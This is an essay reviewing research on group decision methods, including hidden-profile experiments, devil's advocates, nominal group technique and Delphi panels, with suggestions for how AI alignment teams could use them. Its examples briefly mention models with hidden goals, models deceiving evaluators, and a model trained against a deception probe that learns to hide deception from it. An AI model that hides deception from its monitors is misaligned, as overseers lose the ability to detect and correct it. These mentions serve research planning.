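Disagreement helped even when everyone was wrong. Groups that disagreed talked for 26 minutes on average and mentioned 71% of the available facts, while groups that agreed talked for 15 minutes and mentioned 54%. One unanimous group stated their preferences, found that they matched, and made the appointment without mentioning any facts about the candidates.

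It made no difference to the decision whether one member disagreed with the other two or all three disagreed with one another. A team that wants this benefit may therefore need only one member who disagrees.

The benefit of disagreement among people who are all wrong is less certain than the table may suggest. Of the groups that disagreed, 12 of 46 succeeded, against 2 of 28 that agreed, a difference that only just reached statistical significance. The benefit of having someone who already favours the best option is larger and clearer, although the experimenters could not choose at random who that person would be. An earlier experiment by Brodbeck, Kerschreiter and colleagues (2001), in *The dissemination of critical, unshared information in decision-making groups*, could not separate the two effects. Half of its groups with three different preferences found the best candidate, but with only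 three candidates, one member of each such group must have been right from the start.

### Assigned critics

A team whose members all agree could ask one of them to play devil's advocate. The social psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubted that this would have the same effect as real dissent, and describes two experiments on the question in *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018).

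In the first experiment, participants sat at computers in groups of four and discussed how much compensation to award in a personal injury case. All of them favoured a low amount. The messages they saw from the others came from a script, in which one person sometimes argued for a high amount. Some participants believed this was the person's real opinion, while others knew that the experimenter had asked the person to play devil's advocate. The arguments were identical. Participants who believed the dissent was real came up with more thoughts of their own and considered both sides, whereas those who faced a devil's advocate thought of more reasons to support their original view.

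The second experiment, which Nemeth and colleagues published in 2001, tested whether a more convincing devil's advocate would do better. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds, and participants then listed as many solutions as they could. Even when everyone knew that the devil's advocate sincerely believed the position, the number and quality of solutions did not improve significantly. Participants found more solutions, and more creative ones, only when someone dissented without being asked to.

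Nemeth suggests that people treat someone playing a role differently because they cannot hope to change that person's mind, and because playing a role takes less courage than dissenting. The request alone could cancel the benefit, even though the beliefs and the words were the same. But Nemeth measured what individuals thought and proposed after a scripted exchange. Neither experiment tested whether a group reached a better decision.

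Results for devil's advocates are more favorable in experiments that measure decisions. Waddell, Roberto and Yoon found in *Uncovering hidden profiles* (2013) that groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that discussed freely. However, the groups with a devil's advocate also had more personal friction, which could make a decision harder to carry out. The benefit may also shrink when the facts mislead members more strongly. In *Information sampling and group decision making*, Greitemeyer, Brodbeck and colleagues tested a related procedure in which each member argued for a different candidate. The groups discussed more facts, but their decisions did not improve.

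These results are compatible if an assigned critic is better than no critic but worse than someone who actually disagrees. A team lead should first look for a real dissenter and ask that person to explain their objection, and appoint a devil's advocate only if nobody disagrees. The real dissenter may be junior and reluctant to speak. *Amplifying Minority Voices* (2025) proposes a system in which a member privately tells an AI model their objection and the model presents it to the group as its own. This protects the dissenter, but if Nemeth is right, the objection may lose some of its force because the group doesn't see a colleague who believes it.

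Another option is to have everyone criticise the decision. Nicholson and colleagues asked groups to imagine that their choice in a hiring task had turned out badly and to explain why. This helped them share information better and make better decisions, without anyone having to pretend to hold an opinion.

### Fixation on examples

An early suggestion can influence a group even if the person who makes it has no preference, because it serves as an example of what a solution looks like. In 1991 Jansson and Smith studied the effect of examples in engineering design. Their participants worked alone on problems such as designing a car-mounted bicycle rack, a measuring cup for blind people or a spill-proof coffee cup. *Exposure effects in design idea generation* recounts that half of them first saw a picture of an existing design, and that their own designs then shared its features unusually often.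 The result held for four problems.

Jansson and Smith called this design fixation, which they defined as a ["blind adherence to a set of ideas or concepts"]. They found it in experts as well as novices, so experience does not reliably protect against it.

Hiding all examples does not guarantee a wide search either. University of Michigan's *When stuck in a rut, it may be time to try ideas* (2020) describes research in which new engineers who received a problem and no example tended to stick to their own first idea. A team member who works alone for a week may come back with ten versions of one approach.

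Other people's ideas can have the same effect as a picture. In *Collaborative fixation*, Kohn and Smith (2010) ran three experiments in which people received ideas from others while brainstorming. In one, each participant exchanged ideas over a computer with a partner who was secretly working for the experimenters. The partner sent between one and twenty typical ideas from the most common categories. Participants who saw many of these produced about as many ideas as the rest, but their ideas were less novel and came from fewer categories, so counting ideas would not have revealed the problem.

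This narrowing is sometimes useful. The Psychologist's account of the experiments recommends interaction when a group wants to explore a few categories in depth, and time alone when it wants variety. The same conversation could therefore help an alignment team improve a probe but hinder its search for alternatives to probes.

Examples can also make ideas more original. *Fixation or inspiration?* (Sio, Kotovsky and Cagan, 2015) combined 43 design studies and found that people who saw examples produced more ideas resembling those examples and covered fewer categories, as Jansson and Smith would have predicted. Their ideas were nevertheless more novel on average. People who consider fewer kinds of ideas can apparently explore each kind further.

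This seems to conflict with Kohn and Smith's experiment, where participants' ideas were less novel. The kind of example may explain the difference, since the partner in that experiment sent only ideas that most people would have thought of anyway. An unusual example might draw attention to a part of the problem that people would otherwise ignore. If so, a workshop organiser who wants to show examples should avoid the best-known agendas and choose several that have little in common.

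### When a senior researcher speaks first

Suppose the head of a team opens a meeting by saying, "I think we should build a probe." The others now know what an influential colleague prefers, so they may pay less attention to the facts that follow. They also have an example, probably a familiar one, so the alternatives they suggest may be variations on it. If they already leaned towards probes, each has little reason to mention facts about other approaches that the rest don't know.

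These experiments do not show how much seniority adds to the effect, because the hidden-profile groups consisted of students with no authority over one another. Maier observed that leaders tend to dominate discussions, which suggests that a senior researcher's opinion would do more damage than a peer's, but team members may also have good reasons to trust the senior researcher's opinion.

A team could also expect to gain less on an average day than the laboratory groups did, because the experimenters designed the tasks so that nearly everyone's first preference would be wrong. Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt's groups gained 33 percentage points by exchanging facts before preferences. If one in ten of a team's decisions has this structure and the order makes no difference to the others, the team would make about three more good decisions in every hundred. Exchanging facts first takes only a few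 minutes, so it is still worthwhile for a choice that will occupy several people for a year. It matters less for routine choices that the head of the team usually gets right.

Senior researchers often know things that nobody else in the room does. They may remember why an earlier project failed or have seen results that another group never published. They should share these facts early but withhold their recommendations until the others have given theirs. They have much less reason to wait once the team has chosen an approach and wants to develop it in depth.

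## Trials of the nominal group technique

A senior researcher will find it easier to hold back a recommendation if the meeting requires everyone to wait. The nominal group technique (NGT) does this by having all members write before anyone talks. Delbecq, Van de Ven and Gustafson (1975) wrote the standard manual. Delbecq and Van de Ven had compared research on interacting groups, which discuss freely, with research on nominal groups, whose members work separately and then pool their output. They concluded that combining the two should work better than either alone.

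Dunham (1998), in *Nominal Group Technique*, condenses the manual into four steps:

1. **Silent writing.** The leader poses a question, and each member writes down ideas without talking. Nobody has to wait for a turn, and nobody knows yet what the most influential person in the room prefers.
2. **Round-robin listing.** Each member in turn reads out one idea, and the leader writes it where everyone can see it. Talkative members cannot take up all the time, and the group cannot spend twenty minutes on the first suggestion.
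3. **Clarification.** The group discusses each idea on the list. This lets members exchange the facts and objections that the silence kept back, while the leader stops anyone from dominating.
4. **Private voting.** Members rate or rank the ideas on paper, and the leader adds up the results. Someone can support an unpopular idea without having to defend it, and the group has no need to wear down the last people who disagree.

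With NGT, the two unspoken ideas in the probe team's meeting would have been on the board before anyone had praised the probe.

Groups use different versions of the nominal group technique. *The Acute Susceptibility of Nominal Grouping to Negativity* (Burton, 1987) describes one without discussion, one with a vote after the discussion, and one with votes before and after it. A trial of one version may therefore reveal little about another.

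### Why people find more ideas alone

In 1958, Taylor, Berry and Block found that four people working separately produced nearly twice as many ideas as four working together, after duplicates were removed. This contradicted Alex Osborn, the advertising executive who popularised brainstorming, who had claimed in 1957 that the average person can think of twice as many ideas in a group as alone. *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups* (Diehl and Stroebe, 1987) lists 22 such experiments. People working separately produced more ideas in 18 of them, and the other four, which all used pairs, found no difference.

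Diehl and Stroebe tested three explanations for why groups produce fewer ideas than the same number of people working alone. One was that people make less effort when only the group's total counts. Students who were told that their individual output would be compared with someone else's had more ideas, but groups of four still had only 32, against 84 for four students working alone. Another was that people fear being judged. Students working alone had fewer ideas when they expected judges or classmates to assess them, but a further experiment found no clear sign that this fear explained the gap.

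The third explanation is production blocking, which means that people lose ideas because only one person can speak at a time. To test it, Diehl and Stroebe asked 60 psychology students how to reduce unemployment in Germany. Some sat in separate rooms with lights that showed when another group member was speaking, and could talk only when the others were silent.

| Condition | Different ideas per four people |
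|---|---|
| Talking together in one room | 56 |
| Separate rooms, taking turns, hearing each other | 38 |
| Separate rooms, taking turns, not hearing each other | 46 |
| Separate rooms, told to ignore the lights | 103 |
| Working alone, no lights | 106 |

Having to take turns cut the number of ideas by more than half, even when the students could not hear one another. Neither distraction by other people's ideas nor fear of what the group will think can explain this. A shortage of time is also an unlikely cause, since the students who met in one room talked for only 73% of the session. Each condition had only three groups, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the gap is large and fits the earlier experiments.

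Diehl and Stroebe suggested that people can keep only a few ideas in mind while they wait to speak, and so stop developing new ones. In *Production blocking and idea generation*, Nijstad, Stroebe and Lodewijkx similarly proposed that the delay between having an idea and saying it interferes with thinking of the next. Writing ideas down removes this delay. But a later review by Stroebe and Diehl reported that even the best remedies for blocking only brought groups up to the level their members would have reached alone, so the silent writing will probably produce most of a team's extra ideas. A supervisor and a student meeting as a pair may not need it.

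More ideas usually include more good ones. In Diehl and Stroebe's first experiment, four students working alone produced a total of about 13 good ideas when they expected individual assessment, while groups produced 3. The average quality was about the same, so the students working alone had more good ideas because they had more ideas overall.

### NGT against discussion and Delphi

These experiments tested only the first step of NGT, in which members work separately. In 1974 Van de Ven and Delbecq compared the whole procedure with free discussion and with the Delphi method's anonymous questionnaires. Participants wrote a job description for dormitory counsellors. NGT and Delphi groups produced similar numbers of ideas, and both produced more than groups that discussed freely. NGT groups were the most satisfied.

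Seaver (1978), in *Assessing Probability with Multiple Individuals*, objected that neither measure has much to do with the quality of a group's judgement. The task, writing a job description, also suited a count of ideas, because each extra duty makes the description more complete. Listing the ways an evaluation could fail is a similar task for an alignment team, but deciding whether to trust the evaluation is not.

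Trials on judgement tasks have given less consistent results. In 1973 Gustafson, Shukla, Delbecq and Walster asked groups how much more likely a given height was for a man than for a woman. NGT groups gave the most accurate estimates and Delphi groups the least. The groups that discussed freely also gave individual estimates at the end, so they differed from the NGT groups only in not making estimates before the discussion. This is some evidence that committing to a number before discussion improves accuracy.

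Two later trials that Seaver reviews make this advantage look smaller. Gough (1975) used general-knowledge questions and found a slight advantage for NGT. Fischer (1975) had groups predict students' college grades and found almost no difference between the methods. Fischer attributed the conflict with the 1973 result largely to how the researchers had measured error. For example, if a height is 40 times likelier for a man than for a woman, a group that answers 20 looks badly wrong. But if the person was equally likely to be either, that error lowers the probability of a man only from 98% to 95%.

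Seaver then ran a larger comparison, in which ten groups of four answered questions under five conditions, ranging from no contact to a discussion that had to end in agreement. Averaging the estimates people made without contact worked about as well as the other methods. Interaction made the estimates more extreme but less well calibrated, meaning the probabilities people gave matched less closely how often they were right. The kind of interaction made little difference.

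NGT did worst in *A Test of the Nominal and Delphi Techniques* (Boje and Murnighan, 1978). The experiment gave 324 students four estimation problems, such as the diameter of Jupiter, and had them answer each one three times. Between rounds, NGT groups discussed their estimates, Delphi groups exchanged written ones, and the remaining students reflected alone. Boje and Murnighan averaged the estimates instead of using NGT's usual vote. NGT groups were significantly less accurate than the other two conditions, yet their members liked the procedure best. Confidence rose in all three conditions.

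Chance differences between the students, rather than the discussion, may explain much of NGT's poor result. The NGT groups were already the furthest from the correct answers in the first round, before they had heard one another's estimates. On the study's standardised scale, their average distance from the truth was 0.59 in the first round and 0.61 in the last. The Delphi groups started much closer, but their average distance rose from 0.24 to 0.42. A more useful finding is that people liked the least accurate method best, which means that a team cannot judge a procedure by how satisfied its members feel afterwards.

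### Matching the procedure to the task

Much of this conflict disappears when the results are separated by task. There is strong evidence for writing ideas down before discussing them when the task is to generate ideas. NGT is not reliably better than averaging private estimates when the task is to estimate a quantity, so a team estimating how likely a probe is to work could collect everyone's numbers by email and average them. A meeting makes more sense if members have different evidence, which they seldom do with general-knowledge questions.

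Free discussion may work better for reasoning to an answer that can be checked. As in the estimates for hidden profiles, a group does much better when one member who sees the answer can convince the rest than when a majority must see it independently. Similarly, according to Burton's review of earlier studies, interacting groups are better at combining and evaluating information, while nominal groups are better at finding facts and ideas. NGT falls somewhere between free discussion and independent judgment because it allows discussion before the vote, but a leader who moves the group quickly through a list of thirty items may cut off the one person with a proof.

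An alignment team could therefore use NGT to list possible reasons why a model behaved well in testing but badly in use. Once someone has a log file that shows the actual reason, the team should stop the procedure and read the file.

### Mixing solo and group work

A team can also keep the solo phase and drop most of the other rules. *Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea* (Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich, 2010) tested this with 44 product-design students, who invented sports goods and products for student rooms. Groups of four worked together for 30 minutes in the team condition, and alone for 10 minutes and together for 20 in the hybrid condition. Each student took part in both conditions, and every group chose its five best ideas at the end. A panel of 41 business students then rated each idea's commercial value from 1 to 10.

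| | Team | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas per group | 12 | 28 |
| Average value of all ideas | 4.52 | 4.79 |
| Average value of the five best ideas | 5.18 | 6.03 |
| Average value of the five ideas the group chose | 4.77 | 4.63 |

The hybrid groups produced more than twice as many ideas, and their best ideas were clearly better. Girotra and colleagues focused on the best ideas because an innovator would rather have one outstanding idea and 99 bad ones than 100 merely good ones. The same is true of a research team that can easily test its ideas and drop the failures.

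The researchers also examined the common claim that groups do well because members build on one another's suggestions. Team members followed an idea with a similar one more often, but this did not make the ideas better. The researchers measured building by whether consecutive ideas fell into the same categories, such as footwear or convenience. This measure would miss someone repairing a flaw in a colleague's experiment, which is probably what research groups value most in a discussion.

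The size of the hybrid's advantage is uncertain. *Where the Best and Worst Ideas Come From*, an MIT Sloan Management Review article about an earlier version of the paper, reported the opposite result, that teams produced better top ideas than hybrid groups in the same amount of time. The published result also comes from only 11 groups in each condition. The finding that hybrid groups produced more ideas is easier to trust because it agrees with the earlier brainstorming experiments.

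*Effectiveness of Nominal and Interacting Group Decision Processes* describes a trial with nine planning teams of research and marketing staff, who often disagreed because of their different roles. Working separately brought their ratings into agreement but created little joint commitment. Free discussion alone achieved neither, but combining it with separate work achieved both. This result matters when several people must carry out a project together, although their agreement does not show that they chose the right project.

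### Choosing among the ideas

The last row of the table shows the most worrying result for NGT. The five ideas that hybrid groups chose were worth no more than their average idea, so the groups would have done about as well by picking five at random. When 88 students rated how likely they were to buy each product, the hybrid groups' choices scored 4.95, almost the same as the 4.93 average for all their ideas. By this measure the hybrid groups did choose better ideas than the teams, but mainly because they had better ideas to choose from.

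*Productivity is not enough* (Rietzschel, Nijstad and Stroebe, 2006) found that people who worked separately produced more ideas than interacting groups, and that their ideas were more original but less feasible. The ideas they selected were no better than those the interacting groups selected, and neither kind of group selected significantly better than chance. This may be partly because people choose by the wrong standard. *Beyond Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups* (Stroebe, Nijstad and Rietzschel, 2014) reports that people tend to prefer feasible ideas to original ones.

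Poor selection can cancel the whole benefit of generating more. Suppose one idea in fifty is excellent. A group with 12 ideas has a 22% chance of having at least one excellent idea, while a group with 28 has a 43% chance. But if each group then picks five at random, the chance that an excellent idea survives is

1 − 0.98⁵ = 10%

in both cases. The group with 28 ideas benefits only if it can recognise the good ones, for instance by running a quick test of each.

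In the hybrid condition, students' rankings of their own ideas before the group phase predicted the judges' ratings better than the group's rankings did. A team could collect private ratings before the discussion and later reconsider any idea that someone rated highly but the group rejected.

### How a vote can favour compromise

Even if members judge the ideas well, adding up their votes can remove the most promising ones. In a common version of NGT, each member gives 5 points to their favourite idea, 4 to the next, and so on down to 1. Suppose seven members of an alignment team vote on what to do next. All seven give 3 points to extending last year's probe to a larger model, for a total of 21. Three give 5 points to training a model with a known hidden goal, and the other four leave it out, so it gets 15.

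Extending the probe gets 7 × 3 = 21 points, and the hidden-goal test gets 3 × 5 = 15, so the team chooses a project that is nobody's first choice over one that three people think is the best.

This may be the right result if everyone has to live with the decision, as with a shared safety policy. But it is a poor way to choose experiments when a failure wastes a month and a success could change the team's direction. Three researchers may support the unusual idea because they know something the other four do not.

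The scoring also rewards tactical voting. If the three enthusiasts leave the probe off their ballots, it falls to 12 points and their project wins, even though they have not changed anyone's mind or provided new information. Members who realise this may stop voting honestly, which would make the totals a less accurate measure of what they think.

A team can avoid part of the problem by looking at the individual ballots as well as the total. It might choose one project by total score and give a short trial to whichever other idea has the most first-place votes, so that voting narrows the list without removing every idea that divides opinion. Some funding rules similarly let a few enthusiastic reviewers get a proposal funded despite a mediocre average score.

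### When discussion changes the vote

Burton's experiment showed how easily the clarification step can affect the result. A class of 28 students used NGT to find ways to improve campus parking, and voted before and after the clarification discussion. Burton picked two ideas with average scores and secretly asked two students to criticise them. The ideas fell from fifth and sixth place to eighth and ninth. In another class earlier that day, where nobody had been asked to criticise them, the same ideas had finished third and fifth.

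Burton's experiment resembles the test that the valence index still needs, because Burton decided which proposals would receive negative comments. It suggests that comments can change a group's choice rather than merely reflect what members already think. But Burton treated only one class and two ideas, and did not choose the ideas at random.

Across all the ideas, each minute of favourable discussion was associated with a gain of about 3 points, and each minute of criticism with a loss of about 4.7. Burton called this an acute susceptibility to negativity, but the effect was modest. If all 28 students used the 5-to-1 scoring, they had 420 points to distribute, and the loss associated with a minute of criticism was about what an idea would lose if one student who had ranked it first left it off their list.

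Burton suggested leaving out the discussion, especially when a senior person is present. For most research decisions this would probably do more harm than good, since members could no longer share facts that only one of them knows or point out a fatal flaw. An idea should lose votes when someone finds a real problem with it, but not because one critic spoke for longer. To keep long speeches from swaying the vote, the leader can give each idea the same few minutes, ask someone to answer the main objection, and compare the two votes afterwards. If an idea has dropped sharply and nobody can explain why, the group should discuss it again.

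### The question on the board

Because NGT starts from a fixed question, it also depends on whoever writes that question, especially when the problem is ill-structured. In Maier's truck exercise, a group that used NGT to answer "Who should get the new truck?" might consider all five drivers fairly and still never think of reallocating the other trucks.

Similarly, if a team asks "How can we improve our probes?", silent writing will produce many suggestions about probes. The team could instead run a first round on "What would have to be true for this model to deceive us without our noticing?" and use the answers to write the question for a second round. Burton's review lists several organisations that have used the technique to identify problems rather than solutions, so this is a familiar use. Two rounds take longer, and the members may still share an assumption that none of them writes down.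 An outsider who reads the question before the meeting is more likely to notice it.

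## Trials of the Delphi method

The nominal group technique still requires a meeting, where one critic who speaks at length can sway the vote. The Delphi method replaces the meeting with anonymous questionnaires, and an organiser summarises the answers for the experts between rounds.

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, a think tank that worked for the US Air Force, began developing the Delphi method in the late 1940s. Early uses ranged from forecasting technology to identifying the likely targets of a military attack. *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) describes the method's aim as obtaining the most reliable consensus of a group of experts. Current descriptions put less weight on consensus. Steiner (2026) lists "aggregation, rather than forced agreement" as a key characteristic of the method.

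Dalkey (1969) explained in *The Delphi Method* that the method has four features, most of which address a fault of ordinary discussion. Anonymity reduces the influence of whoever talks the most. Repeated rounds let people change their minds. The organiser controls what feedback the experts see, usually the median answer and the range of the middle half of answers, which keeps out irrelevant remarks. The result is a statistical summary, such as the median of the final answers, so the experts do not have to agree and everyone's opinion counts.

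*Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) described a version of the method with four questionnaires. Suppose twelve researchers estimate how many months they would need to build a probe that can find a planted hidden goal. The organiser reports that the middle half of the answers lies between 6 and 14 months, and invites anyone outside that range to defend their answer or revise it. A researcher who answered 30 must write an explanation to keep that answer, while one who answered 10 need not. The procedure brings out dissenters' reasons but makes dissent more work than agreement.

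### Why the reviewers disagree

*The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (Rowe and Wright, 1999) reviewed the experiments on Delphi. Delphi did better than averaging people's separate answers in 12 studies, worse in 2, and tied in 2. It did better than free discussion in 5 studies, worse in 1, and tied in 2. It had no consistent advantage over other structured procedures, such as the nominal group technique.

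The first of these results is much stronger than the second. If two methods were equally good and each study that found a difference were a coin toss, a given method would have less than a 1% chance of winning at least 12 of 14 studies and about an 11% chance of winning at least 5 of 6. Counting studies also ignores the size of the differences. *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique*, which accompanied the review, notes that there were few validation studies and that many left out relevant details of their procedures.

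Woudenberg's 1991 review, *An Evaluation of Delphi*, found no evidence that Delphi was more accurate than other judgement methods, and concluded that panels reach consensus mainly because the summary of responses puts pressure on people to conform. Sackman's *Delphi Assessment* (1974), which examined about 150 studies for RAND itself, had gone further and recommended that governments and companies stop using conventional Delphi until someone had validated it.

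The reviewers partly addressed different questions. Woudenberg asked whether Delphi was better than other methods in general, while Rowe and Wright's favourable results come only from comparisons with averaging and free discussion.

How Delphi compares with free discussion also depends on how good the discussion is. In a 1966 experiment by Campbell, Delphi groups forecast 13 of 16 economic indices more accurately than groups that could talk freely, and 2 less accurately. Sackman objected that the talking groups had no leader and had to spend a fixed time on each index. Maier's work on discussion leaders gives this objection some support. Sackman also cited a 1970 experiment by Farquhar in which a face-to-face group did substantially better than Delphi at estimating a complex software task.

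Finally, Sackman judged Delphi as a questionnaire, by how organisers chose their experts, tested their questions and checked their results. A method can be badly run in most applications and still do well in an experiment with clear questions and known answers. Sackman acknowledged that he had suggested, but not proved, that most Delphi results were unreliable. An alignment team can reasonably conclude that Delphi is a decent way to collect estimates if the organiser avoids the faults Sackman described.

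### Agreement without accuracy

Delphi panels nearly always converge. In RAND's experiments, the spread of answers usually narrowed with each round, as Dalkey (1968), in *Experiments in Group Prediction*, reported. Whether the group's answer also improves is a separate matter, as an identity about averages makes clear:

squared error of the average = average squared error − variance of the estimates.

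The variance is the average squared distance between the estimates and their own average. Suppose the true value is 100 and four experts estimate 60, 90, 120 and 150. Their average is 105, which has a squared error of 25. The experts' own squared errors are 1600, 100, 400 and 2500, which average 1150. The variance is 1125, so

25 = 1150 − 1125.

The average is far more accurate than a typical expert because the experts' errors largely cancel out. If the organiser reports the average and everyone moves halfway towards it, the estimates become 82.5, 97.5, 112.5 and 127.5. The average squared error falls to 306.25 and the variance to 281.25, but the difference between them is still 25. Every expert is now closer to the truth and the panel looks much more certain, but the average is no more accurate than before.

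The extra certainty can be misleading. If the true value had been 70, it would have fallen within the range of the first-round estimates but outside the range of the second. Similarly, in Dalkey's data, the group's error for a given spread of answers was larger in the second round than in the first, and Dalkey concluded that the answers had converged too much.

A team should therefore keep the first-round answers and treat their spread as the better measure of uncertainty. It could also ask people to rate their own competence on each question. In Dalkey's experiments, when a group's first answers were close together and its average self-rating was high, its median was off by about 15% on average. When the answers were widely spread and the average self-rating was low, it was off by a factor of at least three. Self-ratings were useful only as a group average, because the people who rated themselves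 highest were not reliably more accurate than the rest.

Some newer Delphi systems, such as the modified version Steiner discusses, aggregate and display the group's answers in real time. A team using one should record each person's first answer before displaying anything, or it will lose the independent estimates that make averaging work.

### Who changes their mind

Rounds improve the average only if the people who know less move more, and in the right direction. In the example, opinions converge whether only the expert at 150 or only the expert at 90 moves halfway to the average. If the expert at 150 moves, the new average is 99.4, which is almost exactly right. If the expert at 90 moves, the average rises to 106.9 and becomes less accurate, even though that expert is now closer to the truth.

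RAND's experiments give some evidence that the less accurate members of a group tend to be the ones who change their answers. Paid university students answered questions such as how many telephones were in use in Africa in 1965, then saw the group's median and quartiles and answered again. The median became more accurate on 89 questions, less accurate on 51 and stayed the same on 80, so about 64% of the changes were improvements. According to Dalkey, students who kept their first answers had been more accurate than those who changed them. As the others moved towards the group, its average therefore moved towards the answers of the better-informed students.

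Feedback seems to have been necessary for this improvement. In one experiment, when students answered a second time without seeing the group's answers, the median improved on 9 questions and got worse on 9. In another, it improved on 4 and got worse on 7.

However, the students responded mainly to the median, not the truth. The further an answer was from the median, the more likely the student was to change it. Among students equally far from the median, those further from the truth moved more, but this effect was much weaker. Delphi therefore works best when being far from the median is a good sign of being wrong. In a hidden profile, or in a field where one researcher has seen an unpublished failure, the outlier may be the person with the crucial evidence.

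Sackman compared Delphi panels to a 1936 experiment by Sherif, who showed people a fixed point of light in a dark room. Such a light seems to drift because the eye has nothing to compare it with. People who reported its movement aloud in small groups soon gave similar answers, although the light had not moved. RAND's students did better, with medians that improved more often than they got worse, but they had some relevant knowledge to draw on. Experts asked about systems that do not exist yet may be closer to the situation of Sherif's participants.

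Later research has tried to separate opinion change from improvement. Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023), in *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*, use the term "virtuous opinion change" for revisions that make an answer better. In their forecasting experiment, people were more likely to revise in small and large groups than in medium-sized ones, but group size had no effect on how much they improved. Organisers therefore cannot assume that many revisions mean a panel's answers are improving.

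Studies of working panels seldom show whether the panel reached the right answer, because they compare people's answers with the group's and not with a known truth. *Nature and Predictors of Response Changes in Modified-Delphi Panels* analysed 1,846 cases from 55 participants to find out what predicted whether people changed their ratings, and whether they moved toward or away from the median. Barrios Cerrejón, Guilera Ferré and colleagues (2021) followed 628 mental health experts through five Delphi studies to examine whether learning how much the panel agreed affected their opinions. Both studies have this limitation, though they can help explain how a panel converges.

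People sometimes have a good reason to revise their answers that has little to do with accuracy. Fish, MacLennan and colleagues (2020), in *"Vicarious thinking" was a key driver of score change in Delphi surveys*, studied panels that choose which outcomes medical trials in a given area should measure. As their title indicates, people often changed their scores after considering someone else's perspective. A surgeon, for example, might rate an outcome higher on learning that it matters to patients. Such changes are useful when a panel is setting priorities, including priorities for alignment research, but another person's perspective in this sense is a poor reason to change a forecast.

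### Reasons or medians

Showing participants one another's reasons is an obvious remedy if the median pulls them too strongly, but the early evidence for it is discouraging. In one RAND experiment, students whose answers fell outside the middle half wrote down their reasons, and the organisers passed on a summary with the next round's statistics. This did not make the answers more accurate compared with a control group that saw only statistics. Another experiment also passed on reasons but had no such control group. Its answers were most accurate in the second round and got worse afterwards.

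This may have been because the students had few good reasons for their estimates. Someone guessing the number of telephones in Africa can explain the guess, but the explanation contains little that others do not know. Dalkey warned that the experiments had only added opinions to opinions, and had never tested the effect of sharing hard information. An alignment panel should learn more from a member who reports "I tried this on two models and it failed" than from another person's intuition.

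People may also pay less attention to reasons when they can see what the majority thinks. In 2011 Bolger, Stranieri, Wright and Yearwood studied people who forecast the results of Australian rules football matches. The majority's opinion influenced their revisions most, whether or not they saw the reasons behind it. Hidden-profile experiments similarly found that people use later facts poorly once they know their colleagues' preferences.

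An organiser could circulate participants' reasons first, collect revised answers, and reveal the median only at the end. In a real Delphi study, Meijering and Tobi (2016) gave some experts only reasons and others both reasons and summary statistics. They measured dropout, opinion change and agreement, but not which kind of feedback made answers more accurate. For an alignment team, the case for giving reasons first rests mainly on the hidden-profile experiments.

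Exchanging information can help most when everyone errs in the same direction, because averaging cannot remove a shared error. In *An examination of group process in judgmental forecasting* (1989), existing work groups forecast sales using Delphi or one of three other techniques, called dictator, consensus and dialectic. All four techniques produced more accurate forecasts than the average of the members' individual forecasts, which were biased. This supports exchanging information before forecasting, but gives no particular reason to do so by questionnaire.

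### Dropouts, vague questions and missing options

A panel can appear to reach agreement because the people who disagree have left. Suppose 12 of 20 experts (60%) endorse a research priority. If 5 of the 8 who oppose it do not return the next questionnaire, support rises to 12 of 15 (80%) and may pass the organiser's threshold for consensus, even though nobody has changed their mind. OTexts' *The Delphi method*, a chapter of a forecasting textbook, recommends only two or three rounds because experts are more likely to drop out as the rounds go on. The organiser should also report how the people who left had answered, and calculate any change in support using only those who answered both times.

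Organisers can also lose people before the first round ends. In one study Sackman mentions, only 19% of those approached responded. To avoid this, organisers keep questionnaires short and promise that they will be easy to complete. Sackman served on two panels and timed the answers, which took about a minute each, or two minutes with detailed comments. This may be enough for a simple estimate, but it is very little time to judge whether an alignment method will work on a system more capable than people.

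Short questions are also often vague. In a 1971 study, experts estimated the average value of a transaction in a future "cashless society", and their first answers ranged from 1 cent to 100 dollars. They were probably imagining different services. An alignment panel would have the same trouble with "When will interpretability be good enough to rely on?" One panelist may be thinking of a tool that catches some planted goals, and another of proof that a model has no hidden goals. Even if their answers converged on the same date, they would be predicting different things.

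A wide spread of answers in the first round can help reveal that participants understood the question differently. Before treating the spread as disagreement about the facts, the organiser should ask a few people at each end what they took the question to mean, and rewrite it if their interpretations differ. The rewritten question needs a new first round, since the old median no longer applies.

Organisers can also cause premature convergence before anyone answers. If they ask experts to rank eight research directions and the list omits the best one, feedback on the rankings will not add it. Readers may still trust the result because it came from a large expert panel. An open first round, in which people propose options and say what is wrong with the question, reduces this risk. But the organisers still have to merge and shorten the proposals, and may discard an unusual one as unclear or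 combine it with something more familiar. Publishing the original proposals alongside the final list would let others check for this.

The lack of a known answer is harder to fix. RAND could score its students because the experimenters had looked up the number of telephones, but nobody can yet score a panel on questions about future AI systems. A team could include some questions whose answers will be known within a few months, such as whether a published result will replicate on a new model. The scores would give only a rough idea of whom to trust. When Dalkey compared students' accuracy on the odd-numbered and even-numbered questions in a set of 20, the correlation was only about 0.4 to 0.6. Someone who forecasts short experiments well may also have no special insight into superintelligence.

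### Mapping disagreement

Conventional Delphi summarises opinion poorly when experts fall into two camps. Suppose half of a panel believes in Adversaria and gives a partial fix a 10% chance of being useful, while the other half believes in Basinland and gives it 90%. The average is 50%, which nobody believes. If the organiser reports this figure and asks both camps to reconsider, some experts may move towards it, and the panel will overlook the question that divides it.

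In 1970 Murray Turoff proposed the policy Delphi, which keeps the anonymous questionnaires and repeated rounds of the original method. *The Delphi Technique* explains that a policy Delphi is meant to generate the strongest possible opposing views instead of a consensus. The organiser chooses participants who are likely to disagree, asks them to add options, and uses the later rounds to find out why their ratings differ.

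Participants rate separate aspects of each option, including its desirability and feasibility. This distinction matters for ill-structured problems. Suppose the option is to train a model until a probe no longer detects deception. One researcher thinks this is feasible but undesirable, because the model may learn to hide deception from the probe. Another thinks it is desirable but doubts that the probe works well enough. Both might give the option 3 out of 10 overall, and a conventional Delphi would record agreement. With separate ratings, the organiser can see that addressing the first objection requires an experiment on evasion, while addressing the second requires a better probe.

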